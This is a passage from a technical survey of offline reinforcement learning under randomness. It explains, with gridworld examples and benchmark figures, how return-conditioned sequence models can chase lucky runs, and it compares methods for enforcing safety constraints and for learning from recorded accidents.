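A small $\epsilon$ isn't enough if the target is rare. Suppose one action always earns 0.99, and another earns 1 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing. Asking for 1 selects the second action, which averages only 0.01. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.01, but the runs that earned 1 are so rare that they cancel the benefit of a small $\epsilon$.

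Good runs can be too rare to learn from even when every move has a certain outcome. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving on a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it. They collected data from a random walk, which usually lost more in the ring than it gained at the goal. Few if any recorded runs had a positive return, so the methods conditioned on a high return never learned to achieve one. A hazard close to the goal can therefore leave too few good runs to imitate, even though the individual safe moves may all be in the data.

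Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an exact condition for when a policy can reliably achieve the outcome requested. Let $I(\tau)$ be a label attached to each run $\tau$, such as its return or whether it survived. With unlimited data and a learner that remembers the whole run so far, label $z$ is reliably achievable if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z).$$

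A trajectory's label must not help predict where a move lands. On slippery ice, "survived" does help, because we can infer from it that the agent didn't slip into a hole. "Took the short route" meets the requirement, because we can infer from it what the agent chose but not how the ice will behave.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues build this condition into a method called ESPER. One network sorts the runs into groups, and another is trained to predict each run's next state using its group. Training penalises groups that help with this prediction but rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions. ESPER then replaces each run's return with its group's average return, and trains a policy to achieve a requested average.

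On the two-route lake, an ideal sorting would put all the short runs in one group, with an average of 0.6, and all the long runs in another, with an average of 0.7. Asking for the highest available average would then select the long route.

In one experiment, a gambling task, one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while ESPER and conservative Q-learning (CQL) both averaged 1, the best possible average. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57 percent of games, CQL 70 percent and ESPER 81 percent. The Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5 percent of them. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with the groups it finds.

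Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the groups with a learned summary $z$ of each run's future. They require that

$$\mathrm{MI}(z;\, r_t \mid h_t) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{MI}(z;\, s_{t+1} \mid h_t) = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the run up to and including the agent's action at step $t$, and MI is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The summary may reveal what the agent will do but not how a reward or slip will turn out. A separate network estimates the average return for each summary. Before an episode, the program samples many summaries and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

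Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the policy's true average return if the networks learn perfectly and the data have the same transition probabilities as the real environment. Deleting the runs that ended in a fall breaks the second requirement. If the 100 falls are removed before ESPER or Dichotomy of Control is trained, the short runs again average 0.9, and both methods choose the short route. A designer who can't keep the runs that fell could at least record how often each route was attempted, because 300 attempts and 200 survivors are enough to recover the risk.

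### The Frozen Lake test

Yang and colleagues tested their method on Gym Frozen Lake. They trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, for 100,000 steps on the standard lake, where it averaged a return of 0.7. They then varied the slipperiness. The agent moved in its intended direction with probability $p$ and to each side with probability $(1-p)/2$, so $p = 1/3$ gives the standard lake. At each level of slipperiness, they recorded 100 runs of up to 100 moves, in which a random action replaced the network's choice with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They tested the agents at the same level of slipperiness as their data.

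The comparison covered behaviour cloning, a Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1, and a "future VAE", which also learns a summary of the future but doesn't specifically exclude luck from it. Yang and colleagues averaged results over five random seeds and plotted them without listing the scores:

| Chance of a random action in the data | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | Decision Transformer, future VAE and Dichotomy of Control performed similarly, and better on less slippery ice |
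| 0.5 | Dichotomy of Control did best at every level of slipperiness |
| 0.7 | Decision Transformer and future VAE had little advantage over cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well |

Removing luck from the label therefore mattered most when the data were poor. Better data contained fewer bad choices that the other methods could treat as good. The test doesn't measure safety directly, because a fall and a timeout both score zero. It also provides little evidence about expert data without accidents, since these datasets kept their failed runs.

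### Newer tests of sequence models

Many comparisons of sequence models with value learning don't test the effect of lucky runs. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) added noise to the agents' actions only after training. With good data and moderate noise, the performance of the Decision Transformer and CQL fell by similar amounts, and CQL is expected to hold up better with worse data or more noise. But none of the training runs were lucky because of that noise, so the models couldn't have learned to rely on such luck.

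*Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis, 2026) also included the randomness in the training data. Its agents controlled which base stations served moving users in a simulated phone network. Half of the 1,000 training runs came from an expert and half from a mediocre policy. When users moved more unpredictably, the mediocre policy sometimes beat the expert by chance.

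On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100, the Decision Transformer fell from 95.1 with limited randomness to 81.5 with high randomness. A Decision Transformer with an added network that estimates average returns fell from 95.6 to 83.0, and CQL fell from 94.6 to 84.8. CQL lost the least and the plain Decision Transformer the most, which fits the theory. But each score comes from 30 test runs, and under high randomness the standard deviation is around 50, so the standard error is about 9 points, much larger than the differences between methods. Helson and colleagues recommend CQL as a default, but note that sequence models can do better when the data contain enough good runs.

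Other researchers change the label only where luck matters. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (2023) uses returns in the predictable parts of a drive and plain cloning in the uncertain parts. This stops the agent from chasing lucky outcomes in the uncertain parts, but it also makes the agent only as careful there as the recorded drivers.

### Choosing among generated plans

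The same filter can work on a generator's output. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes a common "generate-many, pick-one" procedure in which the model produces several plans from the current state, a scoring function ranks them, and the agent takes the first action of the top-ranked plan. Luck can still enter when the program chooses a plan, even if the training data is complete and the generator is perfectly accurate.

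Suppose a generator reproduces the two-route dataset exactly, including the falls. If the agent generates plans until one survives, it takes the short route 40 percent of the time, just like a clone of the survivors. If it generates $N$ plans and follows the one with the highest return, it takes the short route with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac23\right)^N + \left(\tfrac16\right)^N.$$

One plan in three is a lucky short crossing, and the program chooses such a plan whenever it has one. The chance of taking the short route is 50 percent with one plan, 87 percent with five and 98 percent with ten. As the program considers more plans, the real fall rate rises from 17 to 33 percent, although every chosen plan looks safe once there are many to choose from. Each plan includes a prediction of where the agent will slip, but the agent can carry out only the plan's actions.

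Some planners generate only the states and leave another model to infer the actions. *DPDP* (2026) points out that this second model favours the actions most common in the data over those with the highest value. In the corridor on the slippery lake, aiming left, down or right each has a one in three chance of moving the agent from (2,3) to (3,3), so a plan to make that move is equally consistent with all three. Aiming down is the riskiest, but an agent whose data mostly contain "down" will choose it.

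*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) traces this kind of optimism to using one model for both the agent's actions and the world's responses. Its method trains a separate model for each and searches for policies that hold up across several possible futures. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated driving tasks.

*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) also averages over possible outcomes. Its model groups short sequences of actions without using the returns that followed, so it doesn't treat a sequence as a different choice because of a lucky return. A tree search then samples several outcomes for each sequence and compares the averages. The method outperformed CQL, implicit Q-learning and an earlier planner based on a sequence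 model on simulated robots with random disturbances.

On the two-route lake, averaging would correctly favour the long route. But if the short route's reward were 1.2 instead of 0.9, its average would be 0.8, and the same search would choose it even though one in three attempts ends in a fall. To prevent this, the designer has to estimate the risk of a fall separately and set a limit on it.

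## How can a generator be made to obey a stated safety rule?

An agent can't learn which risks to refuse by averaging over chance outcomes, so the designer has to supply a rule. The rule may be a list of forbidden cells, a limit on the total cost of a run, or a temporal logic formula such as "never enter a hole, and eventually reach the goal". The designer can apply it during training, while the generator produces a path, or afterwards, by rejecting paths that break it.

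The floor below, which isn't slippery, gives all of these methods the same problem:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | clear | clear | clear |
| Row 2 | start | forbidden | goal |

The agent can walk through the forbidden cell, but each visit has a cost of 1. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 10. The direct route takes two moves, for a return of 8 and a cost of 1. The detour through row 1 takes four moves, for a return of 6 and no cost. Suppose the dataset contains 80 direct runs and 20 detours, because most of the people who recorded it didn't know the rule. A policy cloned from these runs enters the forbidden cell 80 percent of the time.

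### Requesting a low cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from 2023, works like the Decision Transformer, but the designer requests a total cost as well as a return. In the training data, a detour starts with the (return, cost) pair (6, 0) and a direct run with (8, 1). The designer can therefore change the cost budget without retraining the model.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula for a policy conditioned on a return also holds for a policy conditioned on a requested pair of return and cost. On the small floor, requesting (6, 0) always selects the detour, because only detours match that pair. Requesting (8, 0) makes the formula 0/0, because no recorded run had that return and cost. The network still outputs an action, but the data don't determine which one.

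Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GAS*, trace such failures partly to CDT's inputs, which include both targets but don't give priority to the cost. One remedy is to add training examples for impossible requests. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of this inspired by CDT. They find the recorded run with the highest return within the budget and relabel it with the requested pair of targets. Here, that means labelling some detours (8, 0), so that the greedy request also leads to the detour.

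Requests are less reliable when moves have uncertain results. Bai and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as Brandfonbrener and colleagues', except that it depends on the share of recorded runs that match both the requested return and the requested cost. Safe runs with high returns are often rare in the data, which makes the bound loose for the requests a designer would want to make. As stated, the theorem limits how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost, but safety depends on how far it can rise above it. Similar reasoning should limit that too.

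Bai and colleagues' method gives more weight to runs with high returns and low costs, and penalizes expected cost. The penalty grows whenever the estimated cost is above a reference level and shrinks when it is below. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) consider several budgets at once, such as one for collisions and one for speeding. They found that CDT broke its limits badly when given combinations of budgets unlike those in the data. Their method uses a separate network for each budget to estimate the return achievable within it, then combines the estimates into one target.

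### Training on a formula

A cost total can't express "eventually reach the goal". Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use linear temporal logic over finite traces, a language for statements about sequences that end. They write the rule as

$$G(\neg\text{bomb}) \wedge F(\text{goal}),$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and $F$ means "at some step".

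A program first turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a path one step at a time. For this rule it needs three states: goal not yet reached, rule satisfied and rule broken. During training, the generator produces complete paths, and the automaton computes the probability that each one satisfies the rule. To let the generator learn from this result, the program replaces each firm choice of the next symbol with a mixture that is almost entirely one symbol. Small changes to the generator then produce small changes in the probability. The training loss is

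$$L = \alpha\,(-\ln \hat P) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{data}},$$

where $\hat P$ is the average probability of satisfying the rule, and $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the recorded runs.

On the small floor, let $q$ be the generator's probability of taking the detour. If the route is its only decision and the data loss counts once per run, the loss is smallest at $q = 0.2 + 0.8\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the generator takes the detour in 84 percent of runs and breaks the rule in the other 16 percent. An agent that always takes the most probable action would take the direct route until $\alpha$ passed 0.375, then always take the detour and never enter the forbidden cell.

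Ansarifard and colleagues found a similar switch in ColourBomb, a gridworld with walls, bombs and goals of several colours. Entering a bomb or a goal ends the episode. Their agents always took the most probable action. A plain Decision Transformer and versions with $\alpha$ up to 0.4 hit a bomb in every episode. At 0.6, the agent avoided the bombs but never reached a goal. At 0.8, it reached a goal in every episode without hitting a bomb, and its average return rose from −1.46 to −0.78.

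These results average three training runs on one map. Because the rates are exactly 0 or 1, each trained agent probably repeated a single path, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of episodes. The results also depended heavily on $\alpha$, and the best value came from running the agents in the grid, which an offline designer can't do.

The same loss helped much less with a Trajectory Transformer, which generates states and rewards as well as actions. When the rule only banned bombs, the share of episodes that satisfied it rose from 35 to 50 percent. When the rule also included the goal, the share rose from 1.8 to 4.7 percent, and the agent hit bombs as often as before. Ansarifard and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work.

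### Learning from good and bad runs

Another way to use the rule in training is to sort the recorded runs by it. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2024), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, label the best-paid safe runs "desirable", and all unsafe runs and the worst-paid safe ones "undesirable". They then train the policy itself as a classifier. Each run gets the score

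$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a clone of the whole dataset and $\alpha$ is now a scale factor. A standard S-shaped function turns the score into a probability that the run is desirable, and training makes these probabilities match the labels.

Suppose the new policy takes the detour 90 percent of the time and $\alpha$ is 1. A detour scores $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$, which gives a probability of 82 percent. A direct run scores $\ln(0.1/0.8) = -2.08$, which gives 11 percent. Training would widen this gap by making the detour still more likely.

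In Gong and colleagues' tests on three simulated tasks, training on both desirable and undesirable runs worked best, and training on desirable runs alone worked fairly well. A policy trained only on undesirable runs usually earned very little reward and sometimes had a very high cost, because it had learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. The classifier is used only before deployment, so it doesn't reject anything afterwards. It also learns from the outcomes of whole runs, so on slippery ground it can mistake a lucky run for a careful one.

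### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from recorded examples. To generate a path, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, updating every position in the path at once. The designer can adjust each step to favour safer paths.

One way is to train a second network to predict a path's cost, then adjust the path to lower the prediction. That network has to predict cost from partly denoised paths, and early in denoising, a detour and a direct route both look like noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that such predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost across several tasks.

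Their own method treats cost and reward differently. Its target is the distribution

$$p^*(\tau \mid l) \propto p_\beta(\tau)\;\mathbf{1}[C(\tau) \le l]\;e^{\lambda R(\tau)},$$

where $p_\beta$ describes the recorded runs, $C$ and $R$ are a run's total cost and reward, and $l$ is the limit. The limit determines which paths are allowed, and the reward only ranks those that remain. To approximate this, Chen and colleagues train one model both with and without $l$ as an input. If $s$ is the direction in which a noisy path becomes more probable, each cleaning step follows

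$$(1+w)\,s(\tau, l) - w\,s(\tau, \varnothing) + \lambda \nabla R(\tau).$$

The first two terms exaggerate the difference that the limit makes, and the last one moves the path towards a higher predicted reward.

Suppose the model hasn't learned the limit perfectly and, with $l = 0$, still gives the direct route a probability of 5 percent. If guidance reweights complete paths, which the real sampler only approximates, then $w = 1$ gives the direct route a weight of $0.05^2/0.8$ and the detour a weight of $0.95^2/0.2$, so the direct route's probability falls to 0.07 percent. But the direct route earns 2 points more, so the reward term raises its probability to 0.5 percent with $\lambda = 1$ and 22 percent with $\lambda = 3$.

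To prevent this, Chen and colleagues change the returns that the reward predictor learns from. The agent carries out only the first few steps of each plan before replanning, so they subtract a large penalty from the return of any run that incurs a cost in those steps. A penalty of 10 would lower the direct route's return from 8 to −2, and the reward term would then favour the detour as well.

Their results show the same tension between $w$ and $\lambda$. In a driving simulator with $w$ at 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.08 increased the cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. With $w$ at 8, the cost rose only from 0.11 to 0.21 times the limit, but the reward fell by about a quarter. When they swapped the roles and used gradients to control cost, the agent broke the limit on all five tasks they tried. The method makes 2.1 decisions per second on a powerful graphics processor, which would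 be slow for a real car.

An earlier method, FISOR, steers by whether safety is still possible. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, define a number $h(s)$ that is positive when a state breaks the rule, and then

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t),$$

the worst violation on the best available course from $s$. With $h = 1$ in the forbidden cell and −1 elsewhere, the start has a value of −1, because the detour exists. The action "right" has a value of 1 and "up" a value of −1. The number is also positive in doomed states, where every course ends in a violation.

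FISOR learns these values from recorded steps by reversing the loss in implicit Q-learning, so that it favours the lowest values among recorded actions instead of the highest. Where safety is possible, FISOR trains the policy to maximise reward among the actions judged safe. Elsewhere, it trains the policy only to minimise the violation. Its diffusion model generates single actions, weighted by these values, whereas Chen and colleagues' model generates stretches of a path.

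### Rejecting what breaks the rule

If the designer knows which cells are forbidden, a simple program can check each generated path and reject those that enter one. A generator that reproduces the small floor's data needs five attempts on average to find a detour. The chance that every attempt fails is 11 percent with ten attempts and 1 percent with twenty. The generator needs no retraining when the rule changes, but the check is reliable only if the generator correctly predicts where the moves lead.

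Without a map of the forbidden cells, a program can check actions against a learned estimate of their cost. Hu and colleagues train a transformer on requested returns and costs, as in CDT. They also train two networks, one to estimate each action's future reward and the other its future cost. At each step, the transformer proposes actions for several requested pairs of return and cost. The program discards actions whose estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget, then takes the one with the highest estimated reward. With a budget of 0 on the small floor, it would discard "right", which has a cost of 1, and keep "up".

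Such a check depends on the data containing violations. If every recorded run obeyed the rule, every recorded cost would be zero. A network could then fit the data perfectly by always predicting zero, and the check would allow a step into the forbidden cell.

The cost network also guides the transformer's training, which seems to matter more than the selection step. On a simulated driving task, adding the cost penalty during training reduced the cost from 0.94 to 0.14 times the limit, while adding only the selection step reduced it to 0.91. On a simulated hopping robot, the cost fell from 0.65 to 0.22 times the limit with the penalty, and to 0.60 with only the selection step.

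### When no recorded run obeys the rule

Suppose all 100 people took the direct route. The table compares the methods on the original data and on these, assuming that each model fits its data perfectly:

| Method | What it needs | 80 direct runs, 20 detours | 100 direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, asked for (6, 0) | the reward and cost of each recorded step | always takes the detour | the data don't determine the action |
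| logical loss, $\alpha = 0.8$ | which cells break the formula | takes the detour 84% of the time | depends on the model's guess about an unseen move |
| diffusion with $l = 0$ | the reward and cost of each recorded run | always takes the detour | has no allowed path to learn from |
| checking finished paths | the forbidden cells and where moves lead | takes the detour after five attempts on average | rejects everything |

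More attempts don't help the checker, because every path it receives copies the direct route. If the designer also knows where every move leads, an ordinary route-finding program can find the detour without any recorded runs.

A generator can do better when different runs contain safe pieces that fit together. Suppose one run goes up, right, down into the forbidden cell and right to the goal. Another goes right into the forbidden cell, up, right and down to the goal. Both break the rule, but the first half of the first run and the second half of the second join into a safe detour to the goal. A generator that bases each move on the whole run so far reproduces only the two recorded paths, so a checker rejects all its output. One that bases each move only on the current cell produces the detour a quarter of the time.

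CDT has a further difficulty here. Both runs start with a remaining cost of 1, so a request for zero matches neither. Liu and colleagues propose GAS, which relabels individual steps using shorter stretches of each run. It then estimates the best return available within the budget from each state and trains the policy towards it. Shortening the memory may not be enough by itself, because they found that CDT performed about the same with one step of memory as with ten on a simulated car task.

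OASIS, a 2024 method, reshapes the data before training the policy. Its diffusion model generates trajectories with high reward and few safety violations, and a value-learning algorithm then trains on them. If it raised the share of detours on the small floor from 20 to 90 percent, even a clone would break the rule only 10 percent of the time. This helps when safe runs are rare, but if all 100 runs are direct, the diffusion model could produce detours only by guessing at moves nobody recorded.

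### Results on 38 simulated tasks

Apart from the ColourBomb results, the evidence for these methods comes mostly from simulated robots and driving. The standard test is DSRL, a set of 38 tasks that Liu, Guo and colleagues presented in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Of these, 29 involve simulated robots and vehicles in two physics simulators, and nine involve driving in a third simulator, MetaDrive. To make the data, they trained several safe reinforcement learning algorithms by trial and error under different cost limits, pooled the runs and thinned out similar ones. Unlike a careful expert's record, the resulting runs, about 75,000 in all, mix safe with unsafe behaviour and good performance with poor.

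DSRL divides a method's average cost by the limit and counts the method as safe on a task if the result is at most 1. Chen and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used a cost limit of 10, with 20 test episodes for each of three random seeds. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method was safe, with a dash where a team did not test it:

| Method | Chen and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
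|---|---|---|
| CDT | 16 | 23 |
| FISOR | 27 | 33 |
| OASIS | – | 21 |
| Chen and colleagues' guided diffusion | 36 | – |
| Hu and colleagues' transformer | – | 38 |
| cloning only the safe runs | – | 37 |

The same methods score quite differently in the two tests, so small differences between methods mean little. Hu and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its test results, preferring the highest reward among settings that kept the cost within the limit. This favours every method they tested, and it may explain why their own method's cost is between 0.90 and 0.99 times the limit on 13 of the 38 tasks.

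The simplest method, cloning only the safe runs, did strikingly well. It failed on only one task and had an average reward of 0.41 in Hu and colleagues' test, on a scale where the worst recorded run scores about 0 and the best about 1. Chen and colleagues' method averaged 0.33 in a test that didn't include cloning only the safe runs. The two figures come from different experiments, but they give little reason to think that guided diffusion is safer than discarding the unsafe runs.

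More elaborate methods can earn more reward within the limit. In MetaDrive, Hu and colleagues' transformer earned an average reward of 0.71, compared with 0.36 for safe-only cloning. Gong and colleagues averaged over three cost limits and found a similar gap in MetaDrive, with 0.53 for their classifier and 0.18 for cloning. In Hu and colleagues' test, OASIS kept its driving costs very low but made almost no progress on the task, with an average reward of −0.02.

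Even a perfect DSRL score would not mean that an agent obeyed a ban. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit is 10, an agent can take nine unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe, whereas in ColourBomb a single bomb breaks the rule.

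## How much do recorded accidents help, and what can replace them?

In the earlier example of two lakes, a million expert runs couldn't show whether (3,4) was a hole. One recorded fall there would show that it was. The steps before the fall can also show which nearby cells are dangerous. A designer without such records has to get this information from another source, such as a map, a written rule or a simulation.

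The accidents also have to come from an agent that sees no more than the learner does. On weak-ice Frozen Lake, the expert's runs contain no falls, while an agent that can't see the weak patch falls on a third of its crossings. Walking around the edge is better if more than about 7 percent of crossings end in a fall. Twenty of that agent's crossings would include about seven falls, which would usually be enough to show the learner that the edge is better.

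### How a warning travels backwards

Suppose a corridor has three cells of ice so slick that the agent always slides one cell to the right, whatever it tries to do:

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| junction | slick ice | slick ice | slick ice | hole |

At the junction, the agent can go up onto a safe path or right onto the slick ice. Cells 2, 3 and 4 are doomed states, because an agent there can no longer avoid the hole. A learner that checks only whether the next cell is a hole detects the danger only once it reaches cell 4, three moves after its last chance to avoid the hole.

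Value learning can pass the warning back to the junction. Let entering the hole have a reward of −1 and everything else 0, without discounting. Suppose the data contain all four actions in every slick cell, and each round of updates uses the values from the round before:

| Round | "Right" at the junction | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
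| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The warning stops at the junction, where "up" still has a value of 0.

Four accidents can supply these data if the agent tries a different action in each slick cell every time. One accident isn't enough for standard Q-learning. Three actions in cell 4 would be untried and keep their initial value of 0, so the highest value there would stay at 0 and the accident wouldn't lower any value in cell 3. A learner that considers only recorded actions, as in batch-constrained Q-learning, would carry the low value all the way back after one accident. But it would do the same if one of the untried actions led to safety. With few accidents, the designer therefore has to risk either missing doomed cells or ruling out cells that have an untried exit.

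### Dead-end discovery

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) built a general method on this idea in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. They call doomed states "dead-ends" and learn two undiscounted value functions from recorded runs. For $Q_D$, the reward is −1 for a bad ending and 0 otherwise. For $Q_R$, it is +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise.

For the best possible policy, $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after action $a$. Fatemi and colleagues split it into three parts, each of which depends on the state and the action:

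$$-Q_D^* = F_D + P_D + M_D.$$

$F_D$ is the chance that the action immediately ends the episode badly, and $P_D$ is the chance that it leads directly to a doomed state. $M_D$ is the chance of a bad ending later through bad luck, even if the agent makes the best choices from then on. In a doomed state, these three chances add up to 1 for every action.

They then cap the probability of each action:

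$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

For example, if an action has an 80 percent chance of a bad ending, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

On the slippery version of Gym Frozen Lake, no cell makes a later fall certain. From the corridor cell (2,3), for example, the agent can slide up to the top row and stay there. If it acts to minimize its risk of falling after its first move from (2,3), that risk is 39 percent when it first aims left and 73 percent when it first aims down. Its chance of avoiding a fall is therefore capped at 61 percent for "left" and 27 percent for "down".

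This rule makes dangerous choices rarer, but it doesn't make an episode safe. Suppose every step offers one safe action and one that dooms the agent half the time. The rule lets the agent take the dangerous action on half of its steps. An agent that does so has a 25 percent chance of being doomed at each step and a 94 percent chance over ten steps. A designer who wants few accidents needs something stricter, such as a ban on any action above a certain risk. The rule also gives no guidance in a doomed state, where every cap is zero but the agent still has to act.

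Fatemi and colleagues illustrate the method with LifeGate, a gridworld where the agent has to find a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". Once the agent enters a region of doomed cells, nothing it does can save it, though it may wander for a random number of moves before it reaches a death gate. The researchers learned both value functions with Q-learning and stopped training slightly before it was complete. Thresholds of −0.7 for the first function and 0.7 for the second separated the doomed cells from most others, with a few errors. The second function is a check, because a doomed cell should have no chance of a good ending. The experiment mapped the dangerous cells but did not measure how often an agent using the map would have accidents.

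In larger tasks, neural networks tend to overestimate values, which makes states with no way out look escapable. Fatemi and colleagues note that this reduces false alarms but causes more missed warnings, the worse error for safety. In hospital records of patients with sepsis, their method flagged as harmful more than 12 percent of the treatments given 24 hours before a patient's death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent.

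### Budgets from recorded costs

Sometimes an agent can pass through an unsafe cell, incur a cost and continue. Safety then depends on whether it can finish within its cost limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses recorded costs to estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after each action. At each step, the agent may take only actions for which this cost is within its remaining budget $\delta$, and it learns to choose among them to maximise reward.

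If every move has a predictable result, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget. This fails when results are random. Suppose the budget is 1.2 and an action has no immediate cost. Half the time it leads to a state where the agent must incur a cost of at least 2, and otherwise to one where it need not incur any. The lowest expected cost is 1, which is within the budget, so the action is allowed. But if the agent lands in the first state, its remaining 1.2 can't cover the cost of 2, and no action is allowed.

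Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the next budget to

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. In the example, without discounting, the agent had 0.2 to spare. Its budget becomes 2.2 after bad luck and 0.2 after good luck, which still averages 1.2. They prove that this keeps the expected total cost within the original limit, though an unlucky episode can exceed it.

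In a gridworld with random moves, the method stayed within the cost limit at every noise level where this was possible. It earned slightly less reward than the best possible policy, and the difference disappeared as the moves became predictable. On each of the 38 DSRL tasks, its average cost was within the limit.

The method also learned from near misses. Brahmanage and Kumar used about two years of ship tracks from the Singapore Strait and assigned a cost of 1 whenever a ship came within 555 metres of another. In heavy traffic, the rate of these near misses was 30 percent for the real captains and 26 percent for the learned policy, which reached its destination in 88 percent of tests. Another method cut the rate to 11 percent but never reached the destination. Near misses are easy to obtain, but they can substitute for collisions only if the behaviour that causes them also tends to cause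 collisions.

### A few runs marked as undesirable

Marking a whole run as undesirable is often easier than recording a cost at every step. SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023) learns from a small set of runs marked this way and a large unlabelled set. It estimates which behaviour is typical of the undesirable runs, then gives that behaviour less weight when it clones the unlabelled ones. It assumes that each unlabelled run has either a low or a high cost, with nothing in between.

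Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, drop this assumption. Their model assigns a cost between 0 and 1 to each step. Let $C(\tau)$ be the discounted total for a run, $\tau_N$ a marked run and $\tau_U$ an unlabelled one. Training raises

$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}},$$

which is the model's probability that the marked run is the more costly of the two. The policy then clones the unlabelled runs, with a penalty for predicted future cost.

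On the small floor from the last section, suppose the designer marks a few direct runs as unsafe and leaves the 80 direct runs and 20 detours unlabelled. The model learns by comparing marked runs with unlabelled ones. In four out of five pairs, both runs are direct, so they have the same cost and the model learns nothing. The other pairs raise the cost of moves that only direct runs contain. The model assigns a higher cost to both the step into the forbidden cell and the step out of it, because no run contains one without the other.

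SafeMIL, an earlier method by Burnwal and colleagues, compares groups of runs instead of pairs. A group of ten unlabelled runs from this floor has an 89 percent chance of containing at least one detour, so most comparisons are informative.

For each of six simulated robot tasks, OSIL used 50 marked runs that had earned a high reward at a very high cost. Its costs were close to those of a Constrained Decision Transformer that had the true reward and cost of every step. On most of these tasks, SafeDICE was about as unsafe as plain cloning. Burnwal and colleagues also tried 20, 10 and 5 marked runs on one navigation task. OSIL remained safer than the other methods, but its cost rose as the number of marked runs fell. It also needs plenty of unlabelled data, and it became less safe when they used fewer than the 673 unlabelled runs available for that task.

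The full version of *OSIL* (2026) tests the method with bad labels. OSIL still did better than the alternatives when a fifth of the marked runs were actually ordinary ones. But when the marked set also included runs that had merely earned little reward, no method learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. An agent can fail to earn reward in many ways, so a small set that includes such failures contains too few dangerous runs. A designer should therefore mark only runs in which the agent did the job dangerously.

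### Imagined accidents

People who collect robot data often step in just before a collision. The equivalent in the corridor would be lifting the agent out of cell 4 every time. The recorded data would then include three doomed cells but no unsafe ones, so it would contain nothing from which a value learner could learn that those three are dangerous.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called PROCO. PROCO first trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the best five. In the corridor, these networks could learn from the recorded slides from cell 2 to cell 3 and from cell 3 to cell 4 that a slide from cell 4 leads to cell 5.

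PROCO also needs a label marking cell 5 as unsafe. The designer describes the hazard in words, and a language model writes a short program that labels each state safe or unsafe. The designer asks for a cautious program that also flags states close to a violation. The first flagged states are then nearer to the recorded data, so the prediction networks don't have to predict as far ahead.

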